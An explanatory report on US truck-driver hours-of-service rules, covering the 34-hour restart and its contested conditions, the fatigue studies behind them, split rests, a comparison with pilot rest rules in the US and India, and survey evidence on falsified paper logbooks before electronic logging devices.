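The two-night condition also closed most of a loophole that two-driver teams were using to restart both drivers' counts while stopping the truck for only 24 hours. One driver rested in the berth for 10 hours while the other drove, and then both rested for 24 hours with the truck stopped. The first driver then had 34 hours off and took the wheel, while the second spent another 10 hours in the berth to reach 34. With the condition in place, a team that drove at night had to stop for at least 28 hours.

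Carriers and drivers objected that hardly anyone used the restart to work extreme hours. ATA said drivers used it to simplify their records and schedules. OOIDA cited data in which 67 percent of drivers took at least 44 hours off, and Schneider, a large carrier, reported an average restart of 62 hours. FMCSA replied that the conditions would then hardly affect drivers. A driver who stays below 60 or 70 hours does not need a restart, and one who takes two consecutive days off each week would already meet the conditions.

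That reply is persuasive for regular schedules but leaves out part of the restart's appeal. After a restart, a driver needs to add up only the hours since then, and has the full allowance in reserve if a delivery goes wrong. Once restarts are limited, the driver has to plan when to use one. Still, the industry could not easily argue both that few drivers worked more than 70 hours a week and that a limit of about 70 would do widespread damage. OOIDA complained that the once-a-week condition was meant to stop drivers from exceeding 70 hours a week, and FMCSA agreed that it was.

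Safety groups thought the agency had not gone far enough. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety wanted drivers on the 70-hour cap to restart only once in eight days, which would have brought the average back to about 61 hours. The group also calculated that a driver who spent all duty time driving would already need 167 hours to complete a cycle, so the new condition would delay the next restart by only one hour. FMCSA answered that it was trying to limit duty time, which had risen much more than driving time since 2003. It chose an average of 70 hours to let carriers keep some of the productivity they had gained.

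The condition was also hard to enforce. The California Highway Patrol asked how a roadside officer could tell when a driver had last restarted. The eight days of logs that drivers carry may not go back that far. FMCSA conceded that officers could not always enforce the condition on the road and would have to rely on later checks of carriers' records.

ATA and the safety groups both challenged the 2011 rule in court, from opposite sides. In August 2013 the appeals court, which had twice rejected the restart, upheld it along with both of its conditions. The court struck down only the application of the 30-minute break to short-haul drivers.

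### Congress removes the conditions

The conditions lasted less than 18 months. FMCSA defended them with a field study in *Real-World Hours-of-Service Study Shows Drivers Using New Restart Are More Alert* (2014), but Congress suspended both in December 2014. According to FMCSA's *Hours of Service of Drivers—Restart Provisions* (2019), Congress ordered a larger study and at first required it to show that the conditions had a greater net benefit than the old restart. A year later, Congress required the study to show a statistically significant improvement in *all* outcomes related to safety, fatigue, health and work schedules.

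The study found no significant safety benefit, and in 2017 the conditions became void without a further decision by FMCSA. The agency removed them from the regulations in September 2019. The 34-hour restart therefore applies again without those conditions, and drivers can again average nearly 82 hours a week.

Congress set a lopsided test. A study can miss a real effect, particularly on crashes, which are rare, and a rule that reduced fatigue but did not improve schedules would still have failed. The plain restart never had to pass the same test against the rules it replaced in 2003. FMCSA could not prove the value of its conditions to the standard Congress demanded, but that does not establish that an 82-hour average is as safe as a 70-hour one.

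### Splitting the daily rest

An unbroken 10-hour rest clears the whole daily count, but drivers who use a sleeper berth to split that rest into two parts clear only some of it. When the second part ends, the driver recalculates the 11-hour and 14-hour limits from the end of the first part. The table shows an example for a driver who starts at 6:00 after a full rest and does no work other than driving.

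| Time | Activity | Driving hours left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 6:00–11:00 | Drives | 6 |
| 11:00–14:00 | Off duty | 6 |
| 14:00–20:00 | Drives | 0 |
| 20:00–3:00 | Rests in the sleeper berth | 5 |
| 3:00–8:00 | Drives | 0 |
| 8:00–11:00 | Off duty | 6 |

At 3:00 the driver has rested for 10 hours in all, but the six hours driven since 14:00 still count, which leaves five. The next three-hour rest pairs with the seven hours in the berth, and after it only driving since 3:00 counts. Splitting the rest changes when the driver sleeps, but over any number of such cycles the driver still gets 11 hours of driving for every 10 hours of rest, the same as with an unbroken rest. Splitting does not affect the 60- or 70-hour count.

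Before 2020, the longer part had to be at least 8 hours instead of 7, and the shorter one still used up the 14-hour window. FMCSA relaxed both requirements in 2020 without changing the maximum driving time. One of the two pilot programmes planned for 2027 will go further by letting drivers divide the 10 hours as they like, provided that one part includes at least five consecutive hours in the berth. Two five-hour rests would therefore qualify. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that nine drivers from three carriers tested the procedures for six weeks in spring 2026 and received $600 each. A group that small can reveal problems with the forms and equipment, but it is too small to show whether shorter sleeps cause more crashes.

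Airline pilots have a comparable arrangement called split duty. An airline can give a crew a rest on the ground during a night duty, in suitable accommodation, and leave that time out of the flight duty period. The airline must schedule the rest before the duty begins and may not shorten it afterwards. Duty and rest together may last at most 14 hours, and any rest beyond that counts as duty. The FAA feared that longer combinations would make each day's duty start later than the last, in one example moving from 17:00 to 22:00 and then to 01:00.

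The daily limit still applies when a rest splits an assignment. In a case the FAA considered in 2014, a pilot starts at 22:00, makes four flights and rests for three hours during a 14-hour assignment. That leaves 11 hours of flight duty. The limit for that start time and number of flights is 10 hours, so the schedule is unlawful unless a separate extension applies.

### Pausing the 14-hour clock

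The other pilot programme for truck drivers revives the pause in the 14-hour window that FMCSA dropped from its 2020 rule. The dropped version would have let drivers pause the window for between 30 minutes and three hours, according to Land Line's *FMCSA releases final rule on hours of service*.

A driver starts at 6:00, drives for five hours and then spends three hours off duty while a warehouse prepares the load. Under the current rule, the window closes at 20:00. A three-hour pause would move that to 23:00, so the driver could wait for heavy traffic to clear without losing driving time. The pause would help only drivers whose employers release them from responsibility for the truck during the wait.

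FMCSA rejected such pauses in 2011, saying they let people drive long after fatigue has become extreme. A driver who starts at 6:00 has usually been awake since about 5:00, so by 23:00 the driver has been awake for 18 hours, apart from any nap. If the driver then takes 10 hours off, the next shift starts at 9:00, three hours later than the last. Drivers who commented on a related proposal for longer windows also feared that warehouses would keep them waiting longer.

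However, a pause does not increase the cumulative total. If a driver paused for three hours in each of five 14-hour shifts, 70 hours of work would take 125 hours instead of 110, and the average with a 34-hour restart would drop from 81.7 hours a week to 74. The danger lies in the late hours of a single day, so whether drivers sleep during the pause matters more for safety than how much they work over a month, and the trial will have to measure whether they do.

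### India's longer weekly rest for pilots

A longer mandatory weekly rest for pilots helped disrupt air travel in India in 2025. India's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation, had announced in January 2024 that it would raise the rest from 36 consecutive hours to 48. Airlines objected, the regulator postponed the change, and pilots' unions pressed for it in the Delhi High Court. The 48-hour rest took effect in July 2025. Stricter limits on night flying followed in November, including a cut in the number of night landings allowed from six to two.

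IndiGo, India's largest airline, had too few pilots available to fly its schedule under the new rules. It cancelled about 2,500 flights between 3 and 5 December 2025, affecting more than 300,000 passengers. A truck driver who skips a restart still regains hours as earlier days drop out of the rolling count, but an airline cannot lawfully use a pilot who has missed a required rest. IndiGo therefore had to cancel flights or obtain an exemption.

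On 5 December the regulator exempted IndiGo from some of the night-flying limits until 10 February 2026. For all airlines, it also withdrew an instruction against counting a pilot's leave as weekly rest. The weekly rest requirement was still 48 hours, but airlines could now meet it with days off they already owed the pilot. Pilots' unions protested that the regulator was giving up safety protections to rescue an airline that had had almost two years to prepare. In January 2026 the regulator fined IndiGo 222 million rupees, roughly $2.5 million, after an inquiry blamed the airline for leaving too little slack in its crews' schedules.

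## Whether a long rest restores a tired driver

After 34 hours off duty, a truck driver has the same 60 or 70 hours available as one who has just come back from a month's holiday. Treating the two alike makes sense if four premises hold:

1. Fatigue builds up over several days of work, which gives a long rest something to clear.
2. A rest of the set length clears it.
3. Drivers spend enough of the rest asleep.
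4. Nothing else that matters has built up in the meantime.

There is good evidence that fatigue builds up and that drivers use restarts to sleep. Whether 34 hours is enough seems to depend on whether the driver works by day or by night, and researchers have hardly tested what else accumulates over months and years. A rule that reset an AI agent's action budget would need equivalent premises about what builds up, whether the reset clears it, and what still accumulates over the long term.

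### How sleep debt builds up and clears

Sleep debt is the accumulated shortfall between the sleep a person has needed and the sleep they have had. FMCSA's *Commercial Motor Vehicle (CMV) Driver Restart Study* (2015) tracked when drivers slept, using sleep diaries and wrist monitors that recorded movement. The drivers averaged about 6.5 hours of sleep per 24 hours on working days and about two hours more during restarts. Three earlier studies with wrist monitors had found a similar gap. People who sleep two hours longer as soon as they can are probably carrying a sleep debt. Sleep scientists and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also class anything under seven hours as insufficient.

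Drivers who took more than two nights off slept 8.3 hours a day during the restart, compared with 8.8 or 8.9 hours for those who took one or two nights. This is consistent with people sleeping longest at the start of a rest and returning to normal as their sleep debt shrinks.

Whether 34 hours off makes up for lost sleep depends on how much sleep the driver needs. The fastest legal cycle is 110 hours of shifts and daily rests followed by 34 hours off. If drivers on this cycle sleep 6.5 hours per 24 during the 110 hours and 8.7 per 24 during the time off, a driver who needs 7 hours a day loses 2.3 hours of sleep and then gets 2.4 back. One who needs 8 hours loses 6.9 and gets back only 1.0, and so starts each new cycle almost six hours further behind. This calculation assumes that an hour of catch-up sleep cancels an hour lost, which may not be true, and that someone on 14-hour shifts sleeps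 as long as the drivers in the study, who worked about 10 hours a day.

Fatigue from a single shift clears faster. FMCSA's *Field Study on the Efficacy of the New Restart Provision* (2014) describes research at Virginia Tech that followed 103 truck drivers for about four weeks. A break from driving lowered the risk of crashes, near-crashes and similar events by up to half in the following hour. But a break cannot make up for missing sleep, as the restart is supposed to do.

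### Measuring fatigue with a reaction test

Studies of the restart measure fatigue mainly with the psychomotor vigilance test, in which a person watches a screen and responds as fast as possible each time a signal appears. The full test lasts ten minutes, and a smartphone version lasts three. On the smartphone version, a response counts as a lapse of attention if it takes longer than 355 milliseconds, the time in which a truck at 60 miles per hour travels about 31 feet.

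FMCSA told Congress about an experiment that limited people to 4 hours in bed a night. Their lapses on the three-minute test rose by about one per day. The nights were all equally short, so the continued rise suggests that the effects of lost sleep accumulate.

The test is more reliable than asking people how tired they are, but drivers take it while parked, and it's hard to estimate crash risk from lapses on the test. One study compared people's scores with their driving in a simulator and concluded that the test has limits as a predictor of driving performance.

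### The restart in the laboratory

Between 2008 and 2010, researchers ran two experiments on the restart. In the first, 27 healthy volunteers worked two simulated weeks of five 14-hour days, with 34 hours off in between. About half worked by day and slept at night throughout. The others worked at night and slept by day, but switched back to sleeping at night during the restart.

The day workers had about as many lapses in the second week as in the first, but the night workers had more, so the restart had not restored them. They had as much time for sleep as the day workers but could not sleep enough during the day. Their steering on a driving simulator also became less steady as each night went on. Their own ratings of sleepiness and mood wrongly suggested that they were adapting.

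In the second experiment, 12 volunteers followed the same night schedule but had 58 hours off, enough for two full nights of sleep. This time their lapses did not increase significantly from one week to the next, although some other measures, including steering, still showed slight impairment.

These results support the 34-hour restart for daytime drivers and count against it for night drivers. But the volunteers were few and healthy, and each took only one restart. The day workers may also have had little sleep debt to clear, since they could sleep at night all week. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about daytime drivers who sleep six hours a night and take a restart every week for years.

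### The 2014 field study

FMCSA next sponsored a road study of drivers working their normal schedules. From January to July 2013, researchers followed 106 drivers from three carriers through two working periods of about five days and the restart between them, collecting 1,260 days of data. They compared working periods after restarts that included only one night (a complete stretch from 1 to 5 a.m.) with those after restarts that included two or more.

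Drivers averaged 2.0 lapses per three-minute test after one-night restarts and 1.7 after longer ones. The gap reached 0.8 at night. Drivers also rated themselves slightly sleepier after one-night restarts, at 3.3 versus 3.1 on a nine-point scale. Their lane position varied by 18.8 centimetres versus 18.7, a trivial difference, though the gap reached 1.2 centimetres at some hours.

The study also used wrist monitors to check an assumption behind the laboratory work, that night drivers go back to sleeping at night on their days off. They mostly did, although some people had claimed that they stay on a night schedule. A driver who finishes at 7:00 on Saturday and takes a 34-hour restart is back on duty at 17:00 on Sunday, with only one night to sleep in between.

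However, the drivers who took one-night restarts mostly worked at night and slept by day for the rest of the week. Night work is tiring whatever restart comes before it, so it may have caused some of the extra lapses. Thirty-one drivers took a one-night restart before one working period and a longer restart before the other, so the researchers could compare the same driver after each kind of restart. But if these drivers' working hours changed along with their restarts, night work could still explain some of the difference.

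The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reran parts of the analysis and got the same numbers. GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2015) accepted that a second night reduces fatigue, which seems generous because one-night restarts were so closely tied to night work. FMCSA had written that an increase in lapses raises crash risk, but GAO found little research showing how a difference of 0.3 or 0.8 lapses affects safety on the road.

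GAO also criticised FMCSA for not explaining how it had found the drivers. FMCSA had picked two of the three carriers because they seemed relatively safety-conscious. Many of the drivers with one-night restarts came from a single large city, where local traffic or the type of haulage might have affected their scores. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, the trucking industry's research institute objected that the study covered fewer than 12 days per driver on average.

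### The study Congress ordered

The larger study that Congress demanded when it suspended the two restart conditions ran from March to September 2015. It followed 235 drivers from 95 carriers for up to five months each and covered 3,287 restarts. Drivers took the reaction test three times a day. Cameras and sensors in the trucks recorded "safety-critical events", including hard braking, swerving, speeding and contact with other objects. These events are much more common than crashes, so a study of this size can count them.

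The table combines results from the full study and from FMCSA's *Commercial Motor Vehicle Driver Restart Study Report to Congress* (2017).

| Measure | One night | Two nights | More than two nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts observed | 426 | 1,577 | 1,284 |
| Safety-critical events per 100 hours of driving | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Lapses per test, working days | 2.97 | 2.90 | 3.08 |
| Lapses per test, during restart | 3.16 | 3.20 | 3.59 |
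| Hours of sleep per 24, working days | 6.48 | 6.59 | 6.59 |
| Hours of sleep per 24, during restart | 8.86 | 8.83 | 8.32 |
| Share of working-day sleep between 20:00 and 8:00 | 56% | 78% | 84% |

Drivers did no worse on events or lapses at work after one-night restarts than after two-night ones. They felt somewhat more tired during one-night restarts and rated their sleep lower, but these differences were small and did not carry over into the working week. Comparing drivers with themselves gave a similar result. Of the 129 who took both kinds of restart, 43 had a higher rate of events after one night, 56 a lower rate, and 30 the same rate.

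Drivers who met the once-a-week condition, restarting at least 168 hours after their previous restart, had slightly more lapses at work than those who restarted sooner (3.09 per test against 2.94). This fits the premise that fatigue builds up between long rests. The condition may have given drivers a reason to put off their next long rest.

FMCSA told Congress that the study could not conclusively demonstrate a net benefit from the conditions. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the Transportation Department's Inspector General, who was required to review the work, found that it met the law's requirements and agreed that it had identified no net benefit. The Inspector General checked whether the department had followed Congress's instructions and drawn a fair conclusion, but did not test the restart again.

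In Fleet Owner's *No clear 'net benefit' to overnight restart, FMCSA concedes* (2017), ATA's president said the report "clearly shows there was no benefit". But the Truck Safety Coalition, a campaign group, called the study "junk science" that was "set up for failure".

ATA claims more than the data support. If driving hours were spread evenly over the restarts, only about 60 safety-critical events occurred in the working periods after one-night restarts. By a rough calculation, that is compatible with anything from 30 percent fewer events than after two-night restarts to 20 percent more. The true range is probably wider, because some drivers have many more events than others. The study could easily have missed a moderate effect on safety. But calling it "junk science" is also unfair, since it covered more drivers, more carriers and a much longer period than the 2014 study that safety groups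 preferred.

### Why the two field studies disagree

The 2014 study measured safety mainly through lapses, while the debate over the later study centred on safety-critical events, which depend on traffic as well as alertness. A tired driver on an empty road at 3 a.m. has little reason to brake hard and may set off fewer alarms than an alert driver in the afternoon rush. Event counts might therefore hide some harm from one-night restarts, but this does not explain why the later study also found no significant difference in lapses.

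The drivers also differed. For the 2014 study, FMCSA sought drivers who worked close to the weekly maximum, and those drivers were on duty for about 11 hours per working day. Drivers in the later study worked about 10, so they probably had less to recover from. In the 2014 study, drivers with one-night restarts slept mainly by day during the working week. In the later study, drivers with one-night restarts got more than half of their working-week sleep between 20:00 and 8:00, so the group probably included many people who didn't work regular nights. If one-night restarts mainly harm regular night drivers, the effect would look smaller in a more mixed group.

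Neither study assigned restarts at random. Worn-out drivers may choose a longer rest, which would make long rests look less effective than they are. This could explain why drivers in the later study had the most lapses after restarts of more than two nights, which would otherwise suggest that extra rest makes people less alert. The researchers adjusted for age, weight, health conditions and drivers' reasons for their choice of restart, but they could not adjust for everything that affects how tired a person is in a given week. The drivers also knew they were being filmed, and people who volunteer for that may not be typical.

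A second night of rest probably helps drivers who work nights for most of the week, as it did in the laboratory, and makes little difference to most others. To settle the question, carriers would have to let researchers randomly assign restarts of different lengths for several months.

### What happened on the road

The two conditions were in force for almost 18 months, and GAO looked for their effects in drivers' schedules and crash records. It obtained the hours of more than 15,000 drivers a year at 16 carriers. The share who averaged more than 65 hours per eight-day week fell from 12 to 6 percent after the conditions took effect. Total truck crashes and injury crashes did not change, while fatal crashes may have fallen. GAO had only 15 months of crash data after the change and would not attribute any difference to the rule.

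Both sides quoted GAO's report selectively. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *GAO Report Supports Positive Safety Impact of Hours-of-Service Rule* (2015) listed "fewer fatal crashes" among GAO's findings and quoted the transportation secretary as saying that the changes were saving lives. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that ATA emphasised GAO's doubts about the field study and the lack of evidence on health.

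Crash totals could hardly have shown whether the rule saved lives. FMCSA expected it to save 19 a year, and there were more than 2,500 fatal truck crashes in 2013. A change of less than 1 percent would be too small to distinguish from ordinary year-to-year variation.

One of the industry's objections was that the two-night condition pushed trucks into the morning rush. GAO found that truck traffic did shift from the night to other parts of the day in the limited traffic counts available, but the share of truck crashes between 5 and 9 a.m. did not change significantly.

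### Damage that a long rest may not undo

A night or two of good sleep can restore alertness, but it may do little for a driver's long-term health. The 2015 study cites extensive evidence linking inadequate sleep to obesity, diabetes and high blood pressure. A driver who sleeps 6.5 hours on working days for twenty years could recover well enough each weekend to pass a reaction test and still develop these conditions.

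The economic case for the 2011 rule depended on health benefits. FMCSA estimated that the whole rule would cost $430 million a year and bring safety benefits of $150 million to $390 million, which would not cover the cost. It estimated health benefits of $70 million to $850 million, depending largely on how much sleep it assumed drivers already got. GAO found no data that could be used to test these figures. Carriers and drivers told GAO they had noticed no improvement in health, but 18 months is a short time to see a drop in heart disease or diabetes.

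Congress had asked for evidence on health, but the study it ordered could not fill this gap. The study tracked stress, hours of sleep and sleep quality, while drivers reported existing illnesses only at the start. It also lasted five months, which was too short to see whether different restarts led to different rates of chronic disease.

Long-term damage can also cause everyday fatigue. Obesity is a major risk factor for sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep. One study for FMCSA found apnoea in 28 percent of truck drivers, while a study of employed adults aged 30 to 60 found it in 4 percent of men and 2 percent of women, though the two studies may have defined it differently. Another study followed 744 new truck drivers for two years and found that the most obese had a 55 percent higher crash risk than those who were not obese, after allowing for miles driven. If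 years of short sleep contribute to obesity and apnoea, 34 hours off will restore a driver less well late in a career than at the beginning.

Researchers would need to follow drivers' hours, sleep and health for many years to find out whether a long rest restores a tired driver. The National Academies panel that reported in 2016 had to set priorities for such research and identify the best ways to collect the data, including electronic recorders in trucks. GAO found in 2015 that nobody had a representative set of drivers' schedules. Electronic logs could provide one, but federal law allowed their data to be used only to enforce safety rules.

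## Paper logbooks and how widely they were falsified

Regulators relied on most truck drivers to record their own hours on a paper form from 1937, when the federal log became compulsory, until electronic devices replaced it in 2017. Inspectors could check the form against receipts, but rarely had a receipt for every hour. In survey after survey, many drivers admitted breaking the limits or leaving work out of their logs.

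### A day on the grid

Each page of the log covers 24 hours. eCFR's *Driver's record of duty status* sets out a grid with one row for each of four statuses: off duty, sleeper berth, driving, and on duty but not driving. The driver draws a continuous line along the row that applies, switches rows when the activity changes, and writes down the town where each change happened. The totals for the four rows must add up to 24 hours. The driver also enters the day's mileage, the truck's number and the shipment.

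The regulation includes a sample log for a one-day trip from Richmond, Virginia, to Newark, New Jersey. The driver reports at 6:00, helps load, inspects the truck and leaves at 7:30. After a minor accident, a delivery in Philadelphia and a rest in the berth, the driver reaches Newark at 19:00 and does paperwork until 20:00. The day includes 7.75 hours of driving and 3.5 hours of other work. The driver also stops for an hour's lunch in Baltimore while mechanics repair the tractor. That hour counts as off duty only if the carrier had released the driver, and an inspector cannot tell from the grid whether it had.

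Only the driver may make these entries, and the driver's signature certifies that they are true. Federal guidance allowed corrections with white-out, as long as the driver certified the result. Drivers must keep the log current to their last change of status and send each page to the carrier within 13 days. FMCSA estimated in 2000 that dropping the log would save the industry about 18,000 person-years of paperwork a year. Some drivers may still use paper, including those who need a log on no more than 8 days in any 30-day period and those whose trucks are older than model year 2000.

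### Checking a log against receipts

At the roadside, an inspector can ask for the log and any related papers in the cab. By 2000, FMCSA and the states were carrying out more than two million roadside inspections a year. An inspector who adds up the logged hours can catch honest mistakes and openly recorded violations, but a driver who invents entries can keep them consistent and within the limits. To catch that driver, the inspector has to compare the log with a record that someone else made.

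*Catching Hours-Of-Service Cheaters* (Bray, 2016) gives the example of a driver whose log shows a 10-hour rest in Metropolis, Illinois, a departure at 8:00 and an arrival in Wausau, Wisconsin, at 16:00. But a toll receipt places the truck in Rockford, 413 miles from Metropolis, at 11:00, which would have required an average speed of 138 miles per hour. The driver probably cut the rest short and left between 2:30 and 4:00.

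Carriers must keep supporting documents for six months. eCFR's *Supporting documents* lists five categories: papers showing a trip's origin and destination, dispatch records, expense receipts, messages sent through fleet-management systems, and payroll records. A carrier has to keep at most eight documents per driver per day, plus toll receipts if the driver uses paper logs. In 1994 Congress told the Transportation Department to define these documents, and the current list dates from December 2015.

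Receipts are good for exposing false driving times, because covering a distance takes time. They are much less useful for checking work done while the truck is parked. A delivery receipt stamped 13:00 shows that the driver was at the dock then, but not that the driver had been waiting since 9:00. Comparing records can also mislead. FMCSA described a driver whose time card, kept under labour law, starts at 8:00 while the log shows off duty until 11:00, when the load was ready. Both can be accurate, because labour law and the hours-of-service rules defined working time differently, but an officer who does not know this may cite the driver for a false log.

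These checks take so long that many carriers cannot examine every log. Bray suggests checking the logs of drivers who have crashed or have earlier violations, and those of the previous month's "top performing" drivers.

### What drivers admitted

Breaking the limits and falsifying the log are different offences. A driver who drives for 12 hours and logs all 12 has broken the limit but kept an accurate log. One who logs two hours of loading as rest has falsified the log, even if the true total is within every limit. Surveys have often covered only one of the two offences.

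| Survey | Broke the hours limits | Left work out of the log |
|---|---|---|
| 1,249 drivers in four states, 1990–91 | Almost three-fourths, regularly | No figure |
| About 1,000 drivers at Midwest truck stops, 1997–2001 | 64% had exceeded the 10-hour driving limit at least once | 54% |
| Drivers at Midwest truck stops, 1998 | 54%, more than once a month | No figure |
| Long-distance drivers in two states, 2004 | About as often as under the previous rules | About a third, sometimes or often |
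| 1,094 drivers online, published 2007 | 55% were still doing so deliberately | No figure |
| 1,265 drivers at 32 truck stops, 2010 | 37%, often or sometimes | No figure |

*Long hours and fatigue* (Braver et al., 1992) reports interviews conducted in 1990–91 with drivers at inspection stations and truck stops in Connecticut, Florida, Oklahoma and Oregon. About two-thirds of the drivers said they routinely exceeded the weekly limit on hours. Of the eligible drivers approached, 89 percent took part, so refusals cannot have affected the result much. Drivers at an inspection station also had reason to understate their violations.

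Hertz's 1991 study, cited in Belzer and Sedo's *Why do long distance truck drivers work extremely long hours?* (2017), inferred violations from travel times, so it did not rely on drivers admitting them. Interviewers spoke to truckers at an inspection site in Spokane, Washington, and observers noted when the same trucks reached sites in Minnesota, about 1,200 miles away. The analysis covered solo drivers who planned no pickups or deliveries on the way. At an average of 50 miles per hour, the trip takes 24 hours of driving. The rules then required 8 hours off after every 10 of driving, so a lawful trip needed two rests and at least 40 hours. Assuming that speed, 58 percent of the drivers arrived too soon to have obeyed the rules. Assuming 40 miles per hour, 91 percent arrived too soon. The share depends heavily on the assumed speed, but the study supports the interviews' finding that violations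 were common.

Among the more than 800 drivers covered in 1997 by the University of Michigan's truck-stop survey, FMCSA reported, only 16 percent said that logbooks were generally accurate, and 56 percent said they had worked more than they logged in the past 30 days. A quarter had worked at least 75 hours in the past week. The figures in the table come from a slightly larger group, which Dale Belman of the same university described in Fleet Owner's *HOS rules may force better time management* (2003). FMCSA calculated that a driver who obeyed the 70-hour cap, took two weeks' holiday and averaged 50 miles per hour in every duty hour could cover 153,562 miles a year. One in ten of the long-haul drivers reported 170,000 miles or more. Unless they overestimated or drove in teams, they must have broken the limits by a wide margin.

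In the 1998 survey by the University of Wisconsin in Eau Claire, 45 percent of drivers said they followed the rules, but only 16 percent believed that other drivers' logs were truthful, according to Automotive Fleet.

*Work schedules of long-distance truck drivers* (McCartt, Hellinga and Solomon, 2008) compares driver interviews from late 2003, just before the 14-hour window and the restart took effect, with interviews one and two years later. Drivers reported violations about as often under the new rules as under the old. The figure for hours left out of logs comes from Heavy Duty Trucking's report on the 2004 interviews.

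The lower figure for 2010 comes from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), as reported in ISHN's *NIOSH surveys long-haul truck drivers about safety* (2016). The fall from almost three-fourths to 37 percent may not mean that violations halved, because Braver and colleagues classified drivers as violators from their answers, whereas the NIOSH figure is based on how often drivers called themselves noncompliant. The rules had also changed. And according to *Vital Signs*, a report on the NIOSH survey, the interviewers approached 3,759 eligible drivers and completed interviews with only a third of them. Drivers who were behind schedule, and so more likely to be breaking the rules, may have been the least willing to stop and talk.

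### The dispute over truck-stop interviews

FMCSA concluded from such surveys that 40 to 75 percent of long-haul and regional drivers broke the rules in some way, and it cited false logs as a reason to require electronic recorders. ATA asked Thomas Hubbard, an economist at the University of Chicago, to compare the Michigan sample with a Census Bureau survey of trucks. In Heavy Duty Trucking's *Expert* (2001), Hubbard objected that truck-stop interviews miss many drivers who work close to home or for companies that haul their own goods, and include too many long-distance drivers and owner-operators. The survey therefore could not show that more than half of all truck drivers exceeded the 60-hour cap.

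Michael Belzer, who had used the survey in his work for FMCSA, agreed that it did not represent all truck drivers. But he replied in Heavy Duty Trucking's *Belzer Disputes Criticism of Driver Survey* (2001) that it did represent regional and long-haul drivers, whom the proposed recorder rule targeted. Local drivers in the survey were the least likely to say they underreported their hours, so the share for all truckers must have been lower. But Hubbard's criticism barely weakens the finding for long-haul drivers, who had the most to gain from a false log.

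ATA also wanted FMCSA to rely more on its own audits and roadside inspections, which found far fewer violations. Those lower counts don't settle how common falsification was, because inspectors will pass a well-made false log unless they have a document that contradicts it. Safety researchers argued at a public meeting that interviews were the most accurate source, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Day Two at the Hours of Service Roundtable* (2000). Confidential interviews have their own errors, but they can reveal violations that nobody has caught.

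### Why drivers hid their hours

Most long-haul carriers pay by the mile or by the load, and pay little or nothing for loading and waiting. Belzer and Sedo studied 233 drivers from the Michigan survey who earned an average of 28.6 cents a mile. A typical trip of 858 miles included more than three hours of unpaid work. At that rate, a driver averaging 50 miles per hour earned $14.30 for each hour of driving. An unpaid hour at a dock still counted toward the cap, so a driver who left it out of the log could replace it with an hour of paid driving.

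Belzer and Sedo estimated that drivers would choose to work no more than 60 hours a week if they earned about 39.5 cents a mile, because they could reach their target income sooner. The exact figure is uncertain, since few drivers in the sample earned that much and the model explained only 16 percent of the variation in hours. Using the same survey, Monaco and Williams (2000) likewise found that drivers with higher pay rates or hourly pay were less likely to have had a logbook violation in the past month.

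Low pay is only part of the explanation. In the online survey described in Heavy Duty Trucking's *HOS Survey Shows Most Drivers Have Violated HOS Regs* (2007), only about 17 percent of drivers thought they had to break the rules to earn a reasonable income, while 38 percent said their company expected them to. The respondents were self-selected and may not be typical. But in the NIOSH survey, 73 percent said their delivery schedules were often or sometimes unrealistically tight, and 35 percent often had to wait for a dock. McCartt and colleagues found that tight schedules, long waits and trouble finding a legal place to stop all predicted violations. Belman told Fleet Owner that shippers used trucks and drivers as a "buffer" because keeping them waiting cost the shippers nothing. Some logs are false for more ordinary reasons, such as a driver falling behind on paperwork.

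Drivers who falsified their logs were unlikely to be caught. Bray counts 31,575 false-log violations in 2015, up to mid-December. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers*, about 3 million drivers are subject to the rules, so there was roughly one citation a year for every hundred drivers. Drivers in the online survey estimated that they deliberately broke the rules on six days a month. Even if only one driver in ten did so that often, there would have been more than 600 such days for every citation.

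### Logging work as rest

In the online survey, 78 percent of drivers listed logging duty time as off duty among the most common deliberate violations. Far fewer listed keeping more than one logbook (21 percent) or recording a co-driver as driving (11 percent). Belman likewise found that drivers who underreported their work mostly did it by logging time at loading docks as a break.

Logging non-driving work as rest keeps many hours off the weekly total. According to *Safe rates and unpaid labor*, drivers in the Michigan survey worked an average of 11.4 hours a day, including 8.4 hours of driving. A driver who did this every day for a week and logged only the driving as work would show 58.8 hours, just under the 60-hour cap, after working about 80. The false entry also leaves no trace in the vehicle, because waiting and loading add no miles to the odometer and produce no toll receipts. A driver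 who hides driving, however, has to explain how the truck got where it is.

Before 2004, drivers could also lengthen their working day by logging a wait as a break, because time off during a shift did not count toward the 15-hour limit. The 14-hour window that replaced it keeps running through breaks, which removed that advantage. Belman expected the change to force shippers to waste less of drivers' time. But off-duty hours did not count toward the 60- and 70-hour caps, so drivers still had a reason to log waiting as rest.

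If a driver reports a share *r* of all duty time, a cap of *B* hours takes effect only after *B*/*r* hours of actual work. In the example above, *r* is 0.74, so the 60-hour cap allows 81 hours. A driver can cancel out a stricter cap by reporting a smaller share. If two drivers have each worked 70 hours, the one who logs all 70 has to stop, while the one who logs 52 may keep driving. When people subject to a cap keep their own count, the total depends on how much they are willing to report as well as how much they work. Automatic recording can remove this problem only for the entries drivers no longer make themselves. FMCSA warned in 2000 that even with electronic recorders, letting drivers enter some of the data would make falsification more likely.

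## How an electronic logging device works and what it cannot see

An electronic logging device (ELD) reads a truck's movement from its engine and records driving time automatically. The driver still enters everything else, including loading, waiting and rest, which are the hours drivers most often hid in paper logs.

### From repeat violators to most drivers

In 1995 Congress told regulators to look into "automated and tamperproof recording devices" for trucks. FMCSA proposed compulsory recorders in 2000 but dropped the idea in 2003, saying it could not estimate the costs and benefits, partly because it had not tested any devices. The judges in Washington who reviewed that decision could not "fathom" why the agency had never tried existing recorders on the road, when it had let carriers use them voluntarily for over 15 years, according to a later ruling by the federal appeals court in Chicago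 (Wood, 2011, *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, Inc. v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration*).

FMCSA's next attempt, in 2010, applied only to carriers with a record of violations. A carrier had to put recorders in all its trucks for two years if a single review found that more than 10 percent of the records checked broke the hours rules. The agency had first proposed requiring two such reviews, but decided that this would reach too few carriers. Carriers that failed even one review had a crash rate 40 percent above the general rate for carriers. The penalty applied to whole companies, so a driver with a clean record would have needed a recorder if enough colleagues broke the rules.

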